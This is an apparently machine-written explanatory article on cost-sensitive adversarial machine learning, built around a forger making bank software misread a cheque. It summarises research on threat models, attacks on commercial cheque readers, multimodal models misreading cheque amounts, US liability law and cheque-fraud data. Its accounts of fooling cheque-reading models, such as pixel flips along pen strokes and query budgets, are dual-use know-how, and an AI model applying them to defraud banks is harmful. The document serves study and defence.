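# Cheque forgery and unequal costs in adversarial machine learning: why some misclassifications matter more than others

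## What does it mean that some misclassifications matter more than others?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how learned models behave when somebody alters their inputs on purpose. Most of its experiments concern classifiers, which are programs that assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a classifier might label an email as spam or not spam, or a picture of a handwritten digit as one of the ten digits. Researchers usually score a classifier under attack by counting its mistakes, weighting them all equally.

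Different misclassifications rarely have the same value to an attacker. Suppose a bank uses software to read the amounts on cheques, and a payee has tampered with a cheque for $401. He gains $300 if the software reads $701 but loses $300 if it reads $101. Both errors change the same digit, and a plain count of errors treats them as equally bad. *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* (2020) shows an altered $401 cheque that software in use at US banks read as $701. Research on unequal costs studies what a defender should do when some errors are more harmful than others, and whether preventing the most harmful ones is easier than preventing them all.

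### Classifiers, scores and budgets

A neural network receives its input as a list of numbers. For an image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits used in much of this research, the list holds the brightness of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. The network uses these numbers to compute a score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Many networks rescale the scores so that they add up to one, and people then treat them as probabilities, such as 0.97 for a 4, 0.02 for a 9, and very little for the rest. The scores depend on the network's weights, which a training algorithm adjusts until the predictions fit a large set of labelled examples.

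In late 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that tiny, carefully chosen changes to a picture could change a network's prediction, although people saw hardly any difference. Such a picture is an adversarial example, an input altered on purpose so that a classifier gets it wrong while a person still reads it correctly. The seed class is the input's true class before the alteration, and the target class is the wrong class the network assigns afterwards. In the forger's case, the seed class is 4 and the target class he hopes for is 7.

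"A person still reads it correctly" is hard to put into a formula, so researchers use a distance instead. Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, give a typical definition. Take an input x₀ with true class y₀ and fix a number ε, the perturbation budget. The adversarial examples for x₀ are then all inputs x that meet two conditions:

- no pixel of x differs from the same pixel of x₀ by more than ε;
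- the highest score for x belongs to some class other than y₀.

Zhang and Evans set ε = 0.2 in their digit experiments, so each pixel may change independently by up to a fifth of the range from black to white. Other researchers count how many pixels change, or measure the straight-line distance between the two images' lists of pixel values. None of these measures matches human perception well, as Zhang and Evans concede, but they are precise enough to use in proofs.

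The relevant condition here is the second, "some class other than y₀", which treats all nine wrong digits alike. This is still a standard formulation. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) also requires only that the prediction change. Theorists have been more willing to loosen the first condition. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026), which studies how much data robust learning needs, replaces the distance with an arbitrary known set of allowable alterations for each input. A classifier has overall robustness if it resists every misclassification within the budget, all counted equally. For years, most defences aimed for this.

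### Four goals, and what the forger wants

A full threat model states what the adversary knows and wants, as well as the budget that limits what he can change. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) provides a widely used scheme for classifying adversaries' knowledge and goals. It distinguishes five levels of knowledge. The best-informed adversary has the training data and the complete network. Adversaries at the next three levels have only the network, only similar data, or only the ability to submit inputs and see the outputs. The weakest has only a record of past inputs and outputs. The scheme also distinguishes four goals, which the table applies to a cheque whose first digit is a 4.

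| Goal | What counts as success | On the cheque |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence reduction | The network becomes less sure of its prediction | The software still reads 4, with a lower score |
| Misclassification | The prediction changes to any other class | The software reads anything except 4 |
| Targeted misclassification | An input, which need not resemble anything, lands in a chosen class | Meaningless speckles pass for a 7 |
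| Source/target misclassification | A given input of one class lands in a chosen other class | This 4 passes for a 7 |

The forger's goal fits none of these rows. If the 4 stands in the hundreds place, the readings 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 bring him $100, $200, $300, $400 and $500, while 3, 2, 1 and 0 lose him between $100 and $400. Confidence reduction earns him nothing and may send the cheque to a clerk. Plain misclassification would count a reading of $101 as a success. With a fixed target, if he aims for a 9 and the software reads a 7, the attack counts as a failure even though he is $300 richer. Source/target misclassification comes closest, but it describes only one pair of digits at a time. Ten digits make 90 ordered pairs, and the second digit is higher in 45 of them. The forger's goal is a list of those 45 pairs with a dollar value for each. These values also depend on the digit's place,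 since changing a 4 to a 7 is worth only $3 in the units place.

The unequal costs of misclassifications matter when measuring how well a defence works, even if they add little to a description of the attacker. An adversary who can force any chosen source/target pair can also choose the profitable ones. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) call source/target misclassification one of the strongest goals and note that an adversary capable of it can achieve several others too.

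Averaged over all pairs of digits, the attack in the 2015 paper turned an MNIST digit into another of the attacker's choice 97.10% of the time and changed 4.02% of the pixels. If all pairs were equally easy to attack, a defence that blocked every change to a lower digit and none to a higher one would cut the success rate from 97% to about 49%. That would look like real progress, but a forger who raises the amounts on cheques would gain just as much as before. Papernot and colleagues also measured how hard each pair of digits was to force, but that does not measure how much each misreading is worth.

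Zhang and Evans extend this into a general criticism of overall robustness. Training against every change uses much of a network's limited capacity on changes that no adversary wants. Overall robustness may also be unattainable. They cite a proof by Mahloujifar and colleagues that, for certain kinds of data, no classifier with a constant initial error rate can achieve it. They instead propose cost-sensitive robustness, which is resistance to only those misclassifications within the budget that carry a cost.

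The adversary's gain and the defender's loss are different quantities, so it is necessary to state whose cost is meant. When the software reads a forger's $401 cheque as $701, the forger's extra $300 comes out of somebody's account, and the gain and loss roughly match. When it reads an honest customer's $401 cheque as $101, no adversary gains anything, but the customer is $300 short and the bank has to handle a complaint. Gain and loss also differ in malware detection. Zhang and Evans point out that flagging a harmless program as malicious can be costly in everyday use, although an adversary may profit only when a malicious program is classified as harmless.

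### Where the cheque example comes from

Zhang and Evans credit the cheque forger to the 2016 distillation paper, where the example appears only in a parenthesis. In a list of possible attacks, Papernot and colleagues mention altering the digits on a cheque, for instance to make a network read "a larger amount than written on the check". The example already specifies the direction of the error, but the paper doesn't use it. It treats the cheque as one more case of source/target misclassification, in which any class can be the target, and tests its defence on MNIST digits and small photographs.

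Later the same year, Graese, Rozsa and Boult (2016) opened *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks* with this example, which they set out to dismiss. They reasoned that a bank's network receives only a scan of the forger's picture, and that scanning might remove the alterations. They printed a digit, scanned it, and imitated the damage they found: a shift of one pixel, some noise, a slight blur, and a crop and resize. Then they applied this damage to 10,000 altered MNIST digits, all of which their network had misread. With all four kinds of damage combined, the network read 79.68% of them correctly. When they instead reduced each image to pure black and white, a routine step in handwriting recognition, it read 99.24% correctly. They concluded that for text such altered inputs are "an academic curiosity, not a security threat".

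That was too strong, because the altered digits came from methods aimed at the network alone. The experiment shows that most alterations made without regard to scanning do not survive it. It does not show what happens when the adversary expects the scan or uses only black and white from the start. Graese and colleagues also say, in the last paragraph of their discussion, that the defence does not apply when the input comes straight from the adversary. One of their two examples is a person changing the amount of a deposit into his own account. This is a realistic case, since a payee who deposits by phone controls the image.

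*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), a critical review of the attack scenarios researchers often invoke, raises a different doubt. Even if the misreading worked, a criminal might not bother with it. The bank keeps an image of the cheque. Once a teller compares that image with the amount paid, the mismatch is obvious and the bank reverses the payment, perhaps sooner than it would with an ordinary forgery, where the image and the amount agree.

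Menet, Gagnon and colleagues (2018), in *Spartan Networks*, drew the opposite lesson from the same fact. Their scenario is the most detailed of the period. A bank's computer runs a digit reader, and the attacker holds two accounts so that he can test whether the system is vulnerable by paying cheques to himself. If he can only cause random errors, he can at most disrupt the bank or extort money by threatening to. If he can choose what each digit is misread as, he can turn every digit into a 9 and collect $9,999. If the bank catches him, he can blame the machine, since any human reviewer can see the true amount. The two arguments are compatible. If the true amount stays legible, the bank is more likely to get its money back and the forger is less likely to go to prison. Which effect matters more depends on how fast he can withdraw the cash.

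Menet and colleagues tie different technical goals to different crimes, but their targeted attack has only one goal, an amount made up entirely of nines. In the same year, Zhang and Evans gave different errors different costs. In a scheme they call "loosely motivated" by the forger, the cost of an upward misreading is the square of the difference between the digits. A 4 taken for a 7 costs 9, a 4 taken for a 9 costs 25, and a 4 taken for a 1 costs nothing. They had no cheques either, and used single digits from MNIST, which they call a toy dataset with no obvious costs of its own.

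### The cheapest prediction

Assigning different costs to different errors predates its use in adversarial machine learning. Cost-sensitive learning took shape around 2000 for problems in which nobody tampers with the input but some mistakes are worse than others. *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, an encyclopedia entry by Ling and Sheng (2008), uses the example of cancer: a missed tumour can lead to the patient's death, while a false alarm leads to further tests. Ordinary training ignores this difference because it aims for the fewest errors.

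An early general remedy was MetaCost, which Pedro Domingos published in 1999. As Ling and Sheng describe it, the method first trains many decision trees on resampled versions of the data and uses them together to estimate how probable each class is for each training example. It then relabels every example according to the costs and trains an ordinary classifier on the new labels. The principle behind the relabelling received its standard statement two years later, when Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set out the theory. The classifier should predict the class with the lowest expected cost. Write P(j | x) for the probability that input x truly belongs to class j, and C(j, k) for the cost of taking class j for class k. Then

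expected cost of predicting k = Σⱼ P(j | x) × C(j, k),

where the sum runs over all classes j, and the rule picks the k for which this is smallest.

With two classes the rule becomes a threshold. Let p be the probability that a tumour is malignant, let a missed tumour cost 10 and a false alarm 1, and let correct answers cost nothing. A prediction of "benign" is wrong with probability p, so its expected cost is 10p. A prediction of "malignant" is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is 1 − p. "Malignant" is the cheaper answer, or at least no dearer, when

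1 − p ≤ 10p, that is, when p ≥ 1/11, or about 9%.

In general the threshold is the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the two costs. Equal costs give one half, the threshold an ordinary two-class classifier uses. At p = 0.2 the tumour is probably harmless, but "benign" has an expected cost of 2 and "malignant" one of 0.8, so the rule chooses "malignant". For Elkan, the essential point is that it can be right to act as if one class were true when another is more probable. His example is a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate.

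Changing the training data can achieve the same result as moving the threshold. Elkan proves that a learner with a threshold of one half will behave as if it used the cost-based threshold, if the proportion of the two classes in its training data is first adjusted. For the tumours, this means keeping only a tenth of the benign examples. He still advises against this, at least for decision trees and Bayesian methods, because changing the proportions has little effect on them. He recommends training on the data as they are and using the probabilities to find the decision with the lowest expected cost.

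Suppose a bank's software must decide whether the first digit of a cheque is a 4 or a 7. Paying $701 on a $401 cheque costs the bank $300, and paying $401 on a $701 cheque costs it $20 in correspondence with an annoyed customer. By the formula, the software should read a 7 only if the probability of a 7 is at least 300/320, or 93.75%. This caution is sensible when the handwriting is smudged or hurried.

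The rule does much less against a forger, who can alter the 4 until the network's score for a 7 is 0.99. The expected cost of paying $701 is then 0.01 × $300 = $3, and that of paying $401 is 0.99 × $20 = $19.80, so the rule selects $701. The arithmetic is correct, but the rule uses the network's score as P(j | x), and the forger controls that score. P(j | x) should be the share of true sevens among inputs like this one. Among cheques that a forger has altered to look like sevens to the network, that share is close to zero, whatever the score.

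The assumption can easily fail even without an adversary. Ling and Sheng observe that methods that compute a threshold from the costs need accurate probability estimates, and Elkan warns that naive Bayes, a simple and popular classifier, usually puts its estimates too close to 0 or 1. A bank can correct such errors by comparing the scores with what the cheques really said, but the correction holds for cheques it has already seen, and the forger designs his afterwards. The rule does force him to push the score further, because it moves the threshold from 50% to 93.75%. How much harder that makes his work depends on the network.

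Zhang and Evans tested this on MNIST with the same costs as before, except that each downward error also had a cost of 0.1. They trained one network in the ordinary way and another with a cost-sensitive method, which builds the costs into training. On unaltered digits, the cost-sensitive network made more errors (2.57% against 0.91%), but they were less costly, so the average cost per digit fell from 0.054 to 0.016. They then computed a "robust cost" by adding up, for each test image, the costs of all the errors that a mathematical proof cannot exclude within the budget of ε = 0.2, and averaging these totals over the images. The robust cost was 85.197 for both networks.

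The two networks tie exactly because 85.197 is the highest robust cost possible on these test images. A network reaches it when the proof fails for every costly error on every image, so the cost-sensitive training brought no provable protection. The experiment doesn't show whether an actual attack would have had slightly more trouble with the second network than with the first, because small differences don't appear when both scores are at the maximum. The measure can still detect a large difference, since a third network, which Zhang and Evans trained against alterations within the budget while counting every error equally, had a robust cost of 1.982.

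## Could a forger profit by making a bank's software misread a cheque?

A forger who wants $701 for a $401 cheque has to do more than make one network misread the 4 as a 7, because cheque-reading software usually reads the amount twice, compares the results, and passes doubtful cheques to a person. Researchers have still made commercial software misread cheques, and in every example they published, the error favoured the payee. It is much less clear whether a forger could keep the money, since US law puts the loss on the bank where he deposited the cheque, and that bank can identify his account. Older methods of forgery also bring in far more money.

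### How the software reads an amount

A cheque states its amount twice, in digits (the courtesy amount) and in words (the legal amount). One of the first commercially useful cheque readers read only the courtesy amount. Several US banks began using it in June 1996, inside machines made by NCR, and it was soon reading millions of cheques a day.

The software began by looking for the places on the cheque that might hold the amount. This is difficult on a business cheque, where the cheque number and the date are also strings of digits. Handwritten digits often touch, so the software cut the ink in each candidate into pieces and tried different ways of grouping them into characters. A neural network then scored each group as a possible digit, letter or punctuation mark, or as rubbish. The software dropped the many resulting strings that could not be sums of money. It chose the string with the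 best total score among the rest and estimated how probable that string was, given the image. If the estimate fell below a set level, the software rejected the cheque and a clerk read it instead.

Banks considered a cheque-reading machine worth having once it read half of all cheques correctly and got fewer than 1% wrong, leaving the rest to people. On 646 machine-printed business cheques, this one read 82% correctly, misread 1% and rejected 17%. Its predecessor had the same error rate but read only 68% correctly and rejected 31%. At that error rate, a bank that processes a million cheques a day would have about 10,000 wrong amounts to correct, so banks needed ways of correcting misread cheques well before anyone had thought of adversarial examples.

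The rejection level is a compromise between catching errors and turning away good readings. Mor and Wolf (2018), in *Confidence Prediction for Lexicon-Free OCR*, studied this trade-off on several kinds of text, including real scans of dollar amounts from Orbograph, a cheque-processing company. They plot the share of errors that get through against the share of images the system accepts. To explain the plot, they describe a level that rejects 10% of the good readings and removes 80% of the errors. They also point out that the probability the software assigns to its own reading is a poor guide, because it tends to fall as the image gets wider, so a long amount looks doubtful just because it is long. They instead train a second, smaller network to predict when the first is wrong. To get past any such filter, a forger needs a misreading to which the system also assigns high confidence.

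Later systems added a reader for the legal amount, which is the amount written in words. In *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems*, Balkanski, Chase and colleagues describe software of this kind that US banks use for mobile deposits, where a customer photographs the cheque with a phone. The software first converts the photograph to pure black and white (binarisation). One model then reads the digits and another reads the words. If the two readings differ, or if either model has low confidence, the software flags the cheque.

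This check works well against accidental errors. If each reader gets one cheque in a hundred wrong and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on one cheque in 10,000, and the error passes only if they arrive at the same wrong amount. But the errors aren't always independent, because a bad photograph can spoil both readings at once and a forger can alter both fields on purpose.

### Fooling both readers at once

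Balkanski and colleagues licensed cheque-reading software from companies that supply most of the major US banks. They did not know how it worked and saw only its output for each field, a short list of likely amounts with a confidence score for each.

Changes are harder to hide in a black-and-white image than in an ordinary photograph. An attacker can make every pixel of a photograph slightly lighter or darker without anyone noticing. In a black-and-white image, he can only turn black pixels white or white pixels black, and a stray dot on clean paper is easy to see. The researchers therefore changed only a handful of pixels that strongly affected the software's reading, and kept to the edges of the pen strokes, where a change looks like slight roughness in the ink.

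Single readers were easy to fool. On black-and-white versions of MNIST digits, an ordinary network misread 80% of the images after changes to at most 7 of the 784 pixels. Results were similar for a reader of whole courtesy amounts, which the researchers built to Mor and Wolf's design and trained on cheques from a Uruguayan bank. Changing one pixel made Tesseract, a popular free program for reading printed text, misread about half of 100 four-letter English words as other English words.

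This fragility comes from the trained readers and isn't inherent to black-and-white images. The same paper contains a proof that, for two classes, there is a classifier on which an attacker must flip at least √d/8 pixels on average to change the answer for a random image, where d is the number of pixels. The Uruguayan images have about 50,000 pixels, which gives 28 flips. The proof means that no attack is guaranteed to need only a few pixels against every possible classifier. But a bank couldn't use the classifier in the proof to read cheques, because it does little more than report whether an image has more white pixels than black ones.

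The commercial software was much harder to fool than the single readers. An attempt counted as a success only if both of the software's readers gave the same wrong amount, which happened for 19 of the 111 cheques (17.1%). The comparison is rough because the software and images differed from those in the earlier tests, but Balkanski and colleagues also attribute the difficulty of fooling the software to its second reader.

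The researchers report that in 76.5% of the successes, both readers were at least 50% confident in the wrong amount. That figure doesn't match a total of 19 successes, since 14 would be 73.7% and 15 would be 78.9%, though 13 out of 17 would round to 76.5%. Either way, roughly one in eight of the attacked cheques was misread with that much confidence. On the $401 cheque that became $701, both readers were at least 80% confident. The alterations in the high-confidence cases were small, averaging about 12 pixels in the digits and 15 in the words, on images 1,000 pixels wide.

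A forger also cares which wrong amount the software reads, and the experiment is less informative about this. On an untouched cheque, the readers usually assign such high confidence to the true amount that alternatives barely appear in their lists. A wrong amount that is plausible in digits may also be missing from the plausible amounts in words. The researchers therefore targeted whichever wrong amount both readers were closest to outputting, rather than a particular sum. This can turn $401 into $701, but it doesn't rule out a lower amount such as $101.

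The software misread all four cheques the researchers show as larger amounts. Besides the $401 cheque, it read $562 as $862, $72 as $92 and $2 as $3. The researchers don't say whether the other errors raised or lowered the amount, so the share of successful attacks that would have made money is unknown. The four examples are weak evidence that errors tend to raise the amount, since researchers who want to demonstrate a danger to banks have a good reason to print the cases that do.

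The success rate also counts the extra dollar on the $2 cheque as heavily as the extra $300 on the $401 one. *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (2025) offers a better way to score software that reads courtesy amounts. It first separates readings that could not be an amount, such as $047.22, from valid ones such as $0.50. A bank can catch the invalid readings automatically, so they are of no use to a forger. It then adds up the errors in dollars over 10,000 amounts, records the largest single error, and treats the sign of an error as important. A plain error rate can also hide where the errors occur. In the same paper's tests on US postal codes, one classifier had a lower error rate than another nationwide (3% against 7%) but a much higher one in particular regions.

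For each success in the high-confidence cases, the researchers submitted an average of 10,372 altered images, 1,615 to the digit reader and 8,757 to the word reader. They describe the cost per query as significant. The four errors they show would have brought a forger $621, or about $155 each. At that average, he would lose money if a query cost more than 1.5 cents, even if the 92 failed attempts were free. Larger cheques would improve his return. The calculation also assumes that he has access to software that reports its confidence, but a customer who deposits a cheque normally learns only whether the bank accepted it and for how much.

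### When one model reads both amounts

The second reader protects the bank only if it works independently of the first, and a newer way of reading cheques makes that less certain. Multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, can read both amounts from a whole cheque without hand-built steps for finding the fields and cutting them up. In *CARLAR Influence*, Choi, Paul and Singh (2026) tested two of these models, GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, after noticing in internal work at the US bank BNY that the models sometimes returned matching amounts when the amounts on the cheque did not match.

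For the main test, the researchers selected 243 cheques from a public collection. On 124 of them, the recorded digits and words gave different sums. For the other 119, the records lacked one of the two amounts, which the researchers counted as zero. A model that returned equal amounts for any of these cheques was therefore wrong about at least one amount, according to the records. When the researchers blacked out the digits but left the words visible, GPT-4.1 returned equal amounts for 73.7% of the cheques and Claude for 49.0%. The models did so substantially less often when the researchers blacked out the words instead.

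The models may give matching amounts because they fill in the missing digits from the words. This is the obvious explanation, but Choi and colleagues do not claim it, since matches can also come from other errors or from a common default such as zero. Either way, a bank that compares the two amounts will find nothing wrong. The models' stated confidence also often stayed high when the amounts agreed, so rejecting low-confidence readings would miss many of these errors too.

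As a remedy, the researchers also tried showing the model a picture of a table of worked examples before the cheque. This increased by up to 11.5 percentage points the share of cheques on which Claude got both amounts right. The gain was smaller, and not statistically significant, on the 124 cheques with two recorded amounts. The examples also made matching answers less common for Claude but more common for GPT-4.1, so a bank could not assume that adding them to a given model would make the comparison work again.

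None of these cheques had been tampered with, and the makers have since replaced both models, but the result still matters for the forger's chances. Balkanski and colleagues needed five times as many queries for the words as for the digits, and succeeded on only a sixth of the cheques because both readers had to make the same mistake. If a single model reads both fields and lets one determine its answer for the other, altering one field might be enough. This remains a conjecture until it is tested on altered cheques. A bank can reduce the risk by using a separate reader for each field and not showing it the other field.

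### Does scanning remove the alteration?

The main technical objection to the forger's plan came from Graese and colleagues, whose network read nearly all the altered digits correctly after binarisation. This worked because MNIST digits are almost entirely black and white, and the alterations consisted of greys. With a budget of 0.2, a pixel can move by at most 51 of the 255 steps between black and white, so a black pixel rises from 0 to at most 51 and a white one falls from 255 to no lower than 204. A cut-off near the middle restores both to their original values.

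Binarisation does not stop the later attack, which starts from a black-and-white image and turns black pixels white or white pixels black. The result on commercial software therefore refutes the claim that binarisation makes altered text harmless. Graese and colleagues had noted that binarisation might not remove the kind of noise in the 2016 distillation paper by Papernot and colleagues. They expected the filters that clean specks from scanned documents to remove most of it, but did not test this. Such filters may remove fewer of the altered pixels when those pixels touch the pen strokes than when they stand alone on white paper.

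The other half of the objection, which concerns printing and scanning, remains. Graese and colleagues also measured each kind of scanning damage separately. Added noise restored the correct reading for only 28.41% of the altered digits, and a one-pixel shift did so for 65.29%. Cropping the image slightly and resizing it restored 78.28%, almost as many as all four kinds of damage together. The combined damage lowered accuracy on ordinary digits only from 98.96% to 97.66%. Imperfect scanning therefore hurts the forger much more than the bank, but about a fifth of the altered digits were still misread after all four kinds of damage. With a second method of altering the digits, the share was nearly 29%.

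Balkanski and colleagues worked on image files and report no test in which they printed a cheque and photographed it. A personal cheque is about 15 centimetres wide, so each pixel in an image 1,000 pixels wide covers around 0.15 millimetres of paper. Printing or photographing the cheque may well erase a dozen changes of that size. A forger who controls the image file avoids this problem, and Graese and colleagues had exempted that case from their conclusion. The two papers therefore conflict less than their claims suggest. The evidence for a threat is strongest for deposits in which the bank receives only an image.

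### Who pays for the misreading?

Suppose the attack works and the bank credits the forger with $701. Whether he profits depends on who bears the $300 loss and how soon somebody notices the error. In the United States, most of the rules come from the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted with small variations.

Under the first rule, from Iowa Code's *Contradictory terms of instrument* (2026), words prevail over numbers when they disagree. A forger who makes the software misread only the digits gains no right to a larger sum, because the words still fix the amount at $401. If he makes it misread both the digits and the words, the software detects no contradiction, but anyone who looks at the cheque still sees $401 in both places.

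A cheque payment normally involves a depositary bank, which accepts the cheque from the payee, and a payor bank, which holds the account of the drawer (the person who wrote the cheque). The depositary bank usually encodes the amount in machine-readable form, traditionally in magnetic ink along the bottom edge. Under New Mexico Statutes' *Encoding and retention warranties* (2018), whoever encodes a cheque guarantees to the later banks that the encoded information is correct, and must cover any loss if it is not. The text makes no exception for a bank whose software someone has tricked.

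The official comment on this rule gives an example much like the forger's. A drawer writes a cheque for $2,500 and the depositary bank encodes it as $25,000. The payor bank may take only $2,500 from the drawer's account, but it can recover the rest from the depositary bank without first pursuing the person who received the money. In the forger's case, the drawer owes $401, the payor bank gets its $300 back, and the depositary bank, which is the forger's own bank, is left with the loss. That bank has the name he gave and an account from which it may be able to take the money back.

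If the bank makes a downward error, such as encoding a $25,000 cheque as $2,500, the payor bank still owes the full amount, but it can charge the drawer's account for it. It loses money only if the account no longer holds enough, and usually the money is still there. After an upward error, somebody must recover money from a person who may have planned to disappear with it. This is another reason to estimate the defender's losses from upward and downward misreadings separately.

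The rules on alteration probably don't apply instead, though a lawyer might argue that they do. Iowa Code's *Alteration* defines an alteration as an unauthorised change that purports to modify a party's obligation. A dozen changed pixels probably don't do this when every human reader still sees $401. According to the official comment, an encoding error is not an alteration because it does not change the contract between the parties, but the comment deals with a bank's mistake, not a payee's trick.

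The answer makes little difference to the drawer, because under Maryland Code's *Commercial Law § 3-407*, a payor bank that pays a fraudulently altered cheque in good faith can enforce it only on its original terms, which again means $401. But it could matter a great deal to the forger. A fraudulent alteration releases the person whose obligation it affects, so a payee who tampers with a genuine cheque may lose his claim to the original $401 while trying to gain another $300.

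### When does somebody notice?

The drawer has the most reason to notice an upward error, because $701 has left his account instead of the $401 he expected. Under Minnesota Statutes, a customer has one year from receiving the statement to report an alteration, though a bank's account agreement can shorten this to, for example, 30 days (LexisNexis, 2018). The customer may be better protected against encoding errors. According to a reply on the bankers' forum BankersOnline, which is not a strong authority, the duty to report promptly does not cover these errors, and the drawer has up to three years to sue.

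These limits are long compared with the few days a thief needs to empty an account. Even large errors can go unnoticed for weeks. In *Troy Bank and Trust Company v. The Citizens Bank*, reproduced on FindLaw, Citizens Bank accepted a $100,000 cheque in Alabama in December 2009 and encoded it as $1,000. It discovered the mistake 37 days later. The drawer's account at Troy Bank had held $199,083.39 when the cheque first arrived, but most of that was gone by the time Citizens Bank asked for the missing $99,000. Troy Bank paid anyway and then claimed $98,436.43 from Citizens Bank.

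The trial court sided with Citizens Bank, reasoning that Troy Bank should have refused the second payment. Alabama's Supreme Court reversed. It agreed that the original payment had already made Troy Bank liable for the full $100,000, and it held that the encoding guarantee governed the claim. The court said it could find no case in the country that had applied this section of the code. Courts may therefore have rarely considered how the guarantee works when the payee caused the error on purpose.

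Troy Bank's case involved an honest error in the opposite direction to the forger's, so it is weak evidence of how quickly a bank would catch him. It does show that banks don't necessarily compare the encoded amount with the cheque on the day of deposit. Burnett's *Encoding Error Proves Costly* describes a dispute of similar scale, over a misencoded $240,000 cheque from April 2000, that proved expensive for the bank that encoded it.

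The error is easy to prove once somebody looks at the cheque. The Federal Reserve's procedure for correcting amounts that a bank has encoded too low, which FindLaw reproduces with the case, requires a copy of both sides of the cheque that clearly shows the discrepancy. The true amount is just as clear on a forger's cheque, so he can hope to keep the $300 only if he withdraws it before anyone checks and uses an account that does not lead back to him.

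### What cheque forgers do instead

A criminal with such an account can use it for more than misread digits. The best evidence on how cheque forgers work comes from *Mail Theft-Related Check Fraud*, published in 2024 by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime unit. FinCEN examined 15,417 reports that banks and other financial firms had filed between late February and August 2023. The reports covered more than $688 million in completed and attempted transactions, with some double counting. The median amount per report was $14,215 and the average was $44,774. A report can include several cheques, so these amounts are not directly comparable with a single $300 gain, but they are much larger.

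Forgers altered the stolen cheque in about 44% of the cases, used it as a template for counterfeits in 26%, and signed it fraudulently in 20%. When they altered a cheque, they most often changed the payee, followed by the amount, which they typically raised. This supports the cheque example's assumption that forgers are interested in upward errors. But the example is limited, because a thief with a stolen cheque needs his own name or a false one on the payee line, and a misread digit doesn't change the payee. The digit attack suits someone who already has a genuine cheque made out to him.

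Forgers commonly change a cheque by washing it, which means removing the ink with chemicals and writing in new details. Unlike someone attacking the reading software, a forger who washes a cheque needs no access to the software and can choose any amount, rather than being limited to a wrong amount that two networks happen to rate as plausible. Most importantly, a clerk who later compares the image of the washed cheque with the payment finds no mismatch.

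The forgers in the reports tried to avoid people. FinCEN found that they preferred to deposit cheques at cash machines or as images, and that nobody at the receiving bank handles the paper when a cheque is deposited as an image. Some opened accounts online under false or stolen identities to do this. So the conditions that an attack on reading software would need are already common in cheque fraud. The criminals use them to pass washed and counterfeit cheques, and the software doesn't get in their way because it reads the false amount as the forger wrote it.

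Balkanski and colleagues cite a bankers' survey that put US banks' losses from cheque fraud at over $1.3 billion in 2018. FinCEN received more than 680,000 reports of cheque fraud in 2022, nearly double the previous year's number. Reports rose even though Americans were using fewer cheques, according to Federal News Network's *USPS mail theft led to $688M in ‘suspicious activity’*. The decline in cheque use does, however, reduce the reward for developing a new technique that works only on cheques.

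FinCEN's list of methods ranges from crossing out the payee's name to recruiting insiders at banks and the postal service, but does not include attacks on reading software. This is only weak evidence that nobody has attempted one. The analysts looked at cheques stolen from the mail, whereas the payee in the standard example tampers with a cheque that somebody sent him. A bank that found the discrepancy might also mistake it for an ordinary misreading, since it corrects many of those. The 19 cheques misread in a test by Balkanski and colleagues show that the attack can work on commercial software, but they are not a documented case of fraud.

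## How are unequal costs written down?

A forger who raises the amounts on cheques profits from 45 of the 90 ways to misread a digit, and some bring in more than others. Researchers usually record such differences in a cost matrix, a table C with one row and one column for each class. The entry C(j, k), in row j and column k, is the cost of classifying a member of class j as class k. With ten digits the table has 100 entries. The ten on the diagonal are for correct readings and are normally zero, which leaves 90 to fill in.

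Costs need not be money. Elkan mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness. The unit doesn't matter, because multiplying every entry by the same positive number changes no decision. In ordinary cost-sensitive learning, adding the same number to every entry changes no decision either. Adding a number does matter against an adversary, because a zero there marks an error that the defender can ignore. If even a cent were added to each entry, the defender could ignore none of the 90 errors.

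The entries also need a common baseline. Elkan criticises a published matrix for loan applications in which refusing a good customer costs 1, approving a bad one costs 5, and correct decisions cost nothing. He objects that a refusal moves no money, so it should cost the same whoever the applicant is. The 1 is a profit that the bank missed. This objection matters to a bank that wants to add up its results, but less to one that worries about tampering. Altering an application doesn't change the applicant, so the damage is the difference in cost between the right and the wrong decision for the same person, which the criticised matrix records. On a cheque, the natural baseline is likewise the amount the bank ought to pay.

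### Common shapes

The simplest matrices hold only ones and zeros, and a one marks an error the defender wants to prevent. Zhang and Evans tested several such patterns on digits, as well as matrices whose entries differ in size.

| Shape | Non-zero entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single pair | 1 of 90 | A 4 taken for a 9 |
| Single seed | 9 of 90 | A 2 taken for any other digit |
| Single target | 9 of 90 | Any other digit taken for a 1 |
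| Several pairs | 10 or 45 of 90 in their tests | Any odd digit taken for any other digit |
| Real-valued | 45 of 90 in their digit tests | Any digit taken for a higher one, with larger jumps costing more |

A single seed class is appropriate when the defender has one class to protect. If the adversary only cares which class his input is assigned to, the costs can be written with a single target class. For example, a criminal with several kinds of malicious program may want them all to be classified as harmless.

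Later researchers have kept these shapes. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses one or several seed classes, and one or several targets for a single seed. In one of its tests with real-valued costs, on small photographs, one class has three costly targets, with costs of 1, 1 and 10.

Filling in a cost matrix by hand is impractical when there are many classes. *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers* (Hartnett, Lohn and Sedlack, 2019) uses a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, for which the matrix would need 999,000 entries. The paper divides the classes at random into 900 ordinary and 100 sensitive ones, so only four costs have to be chosen. Mistaking one ordinary class for another costs 1, and mistaking one sensitive class for another costs 2. Mistaking an ordinary class for a sensitive one, a false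 alarm, costs 5, and mistaking a sensitive class for an ordinary one costs 200.

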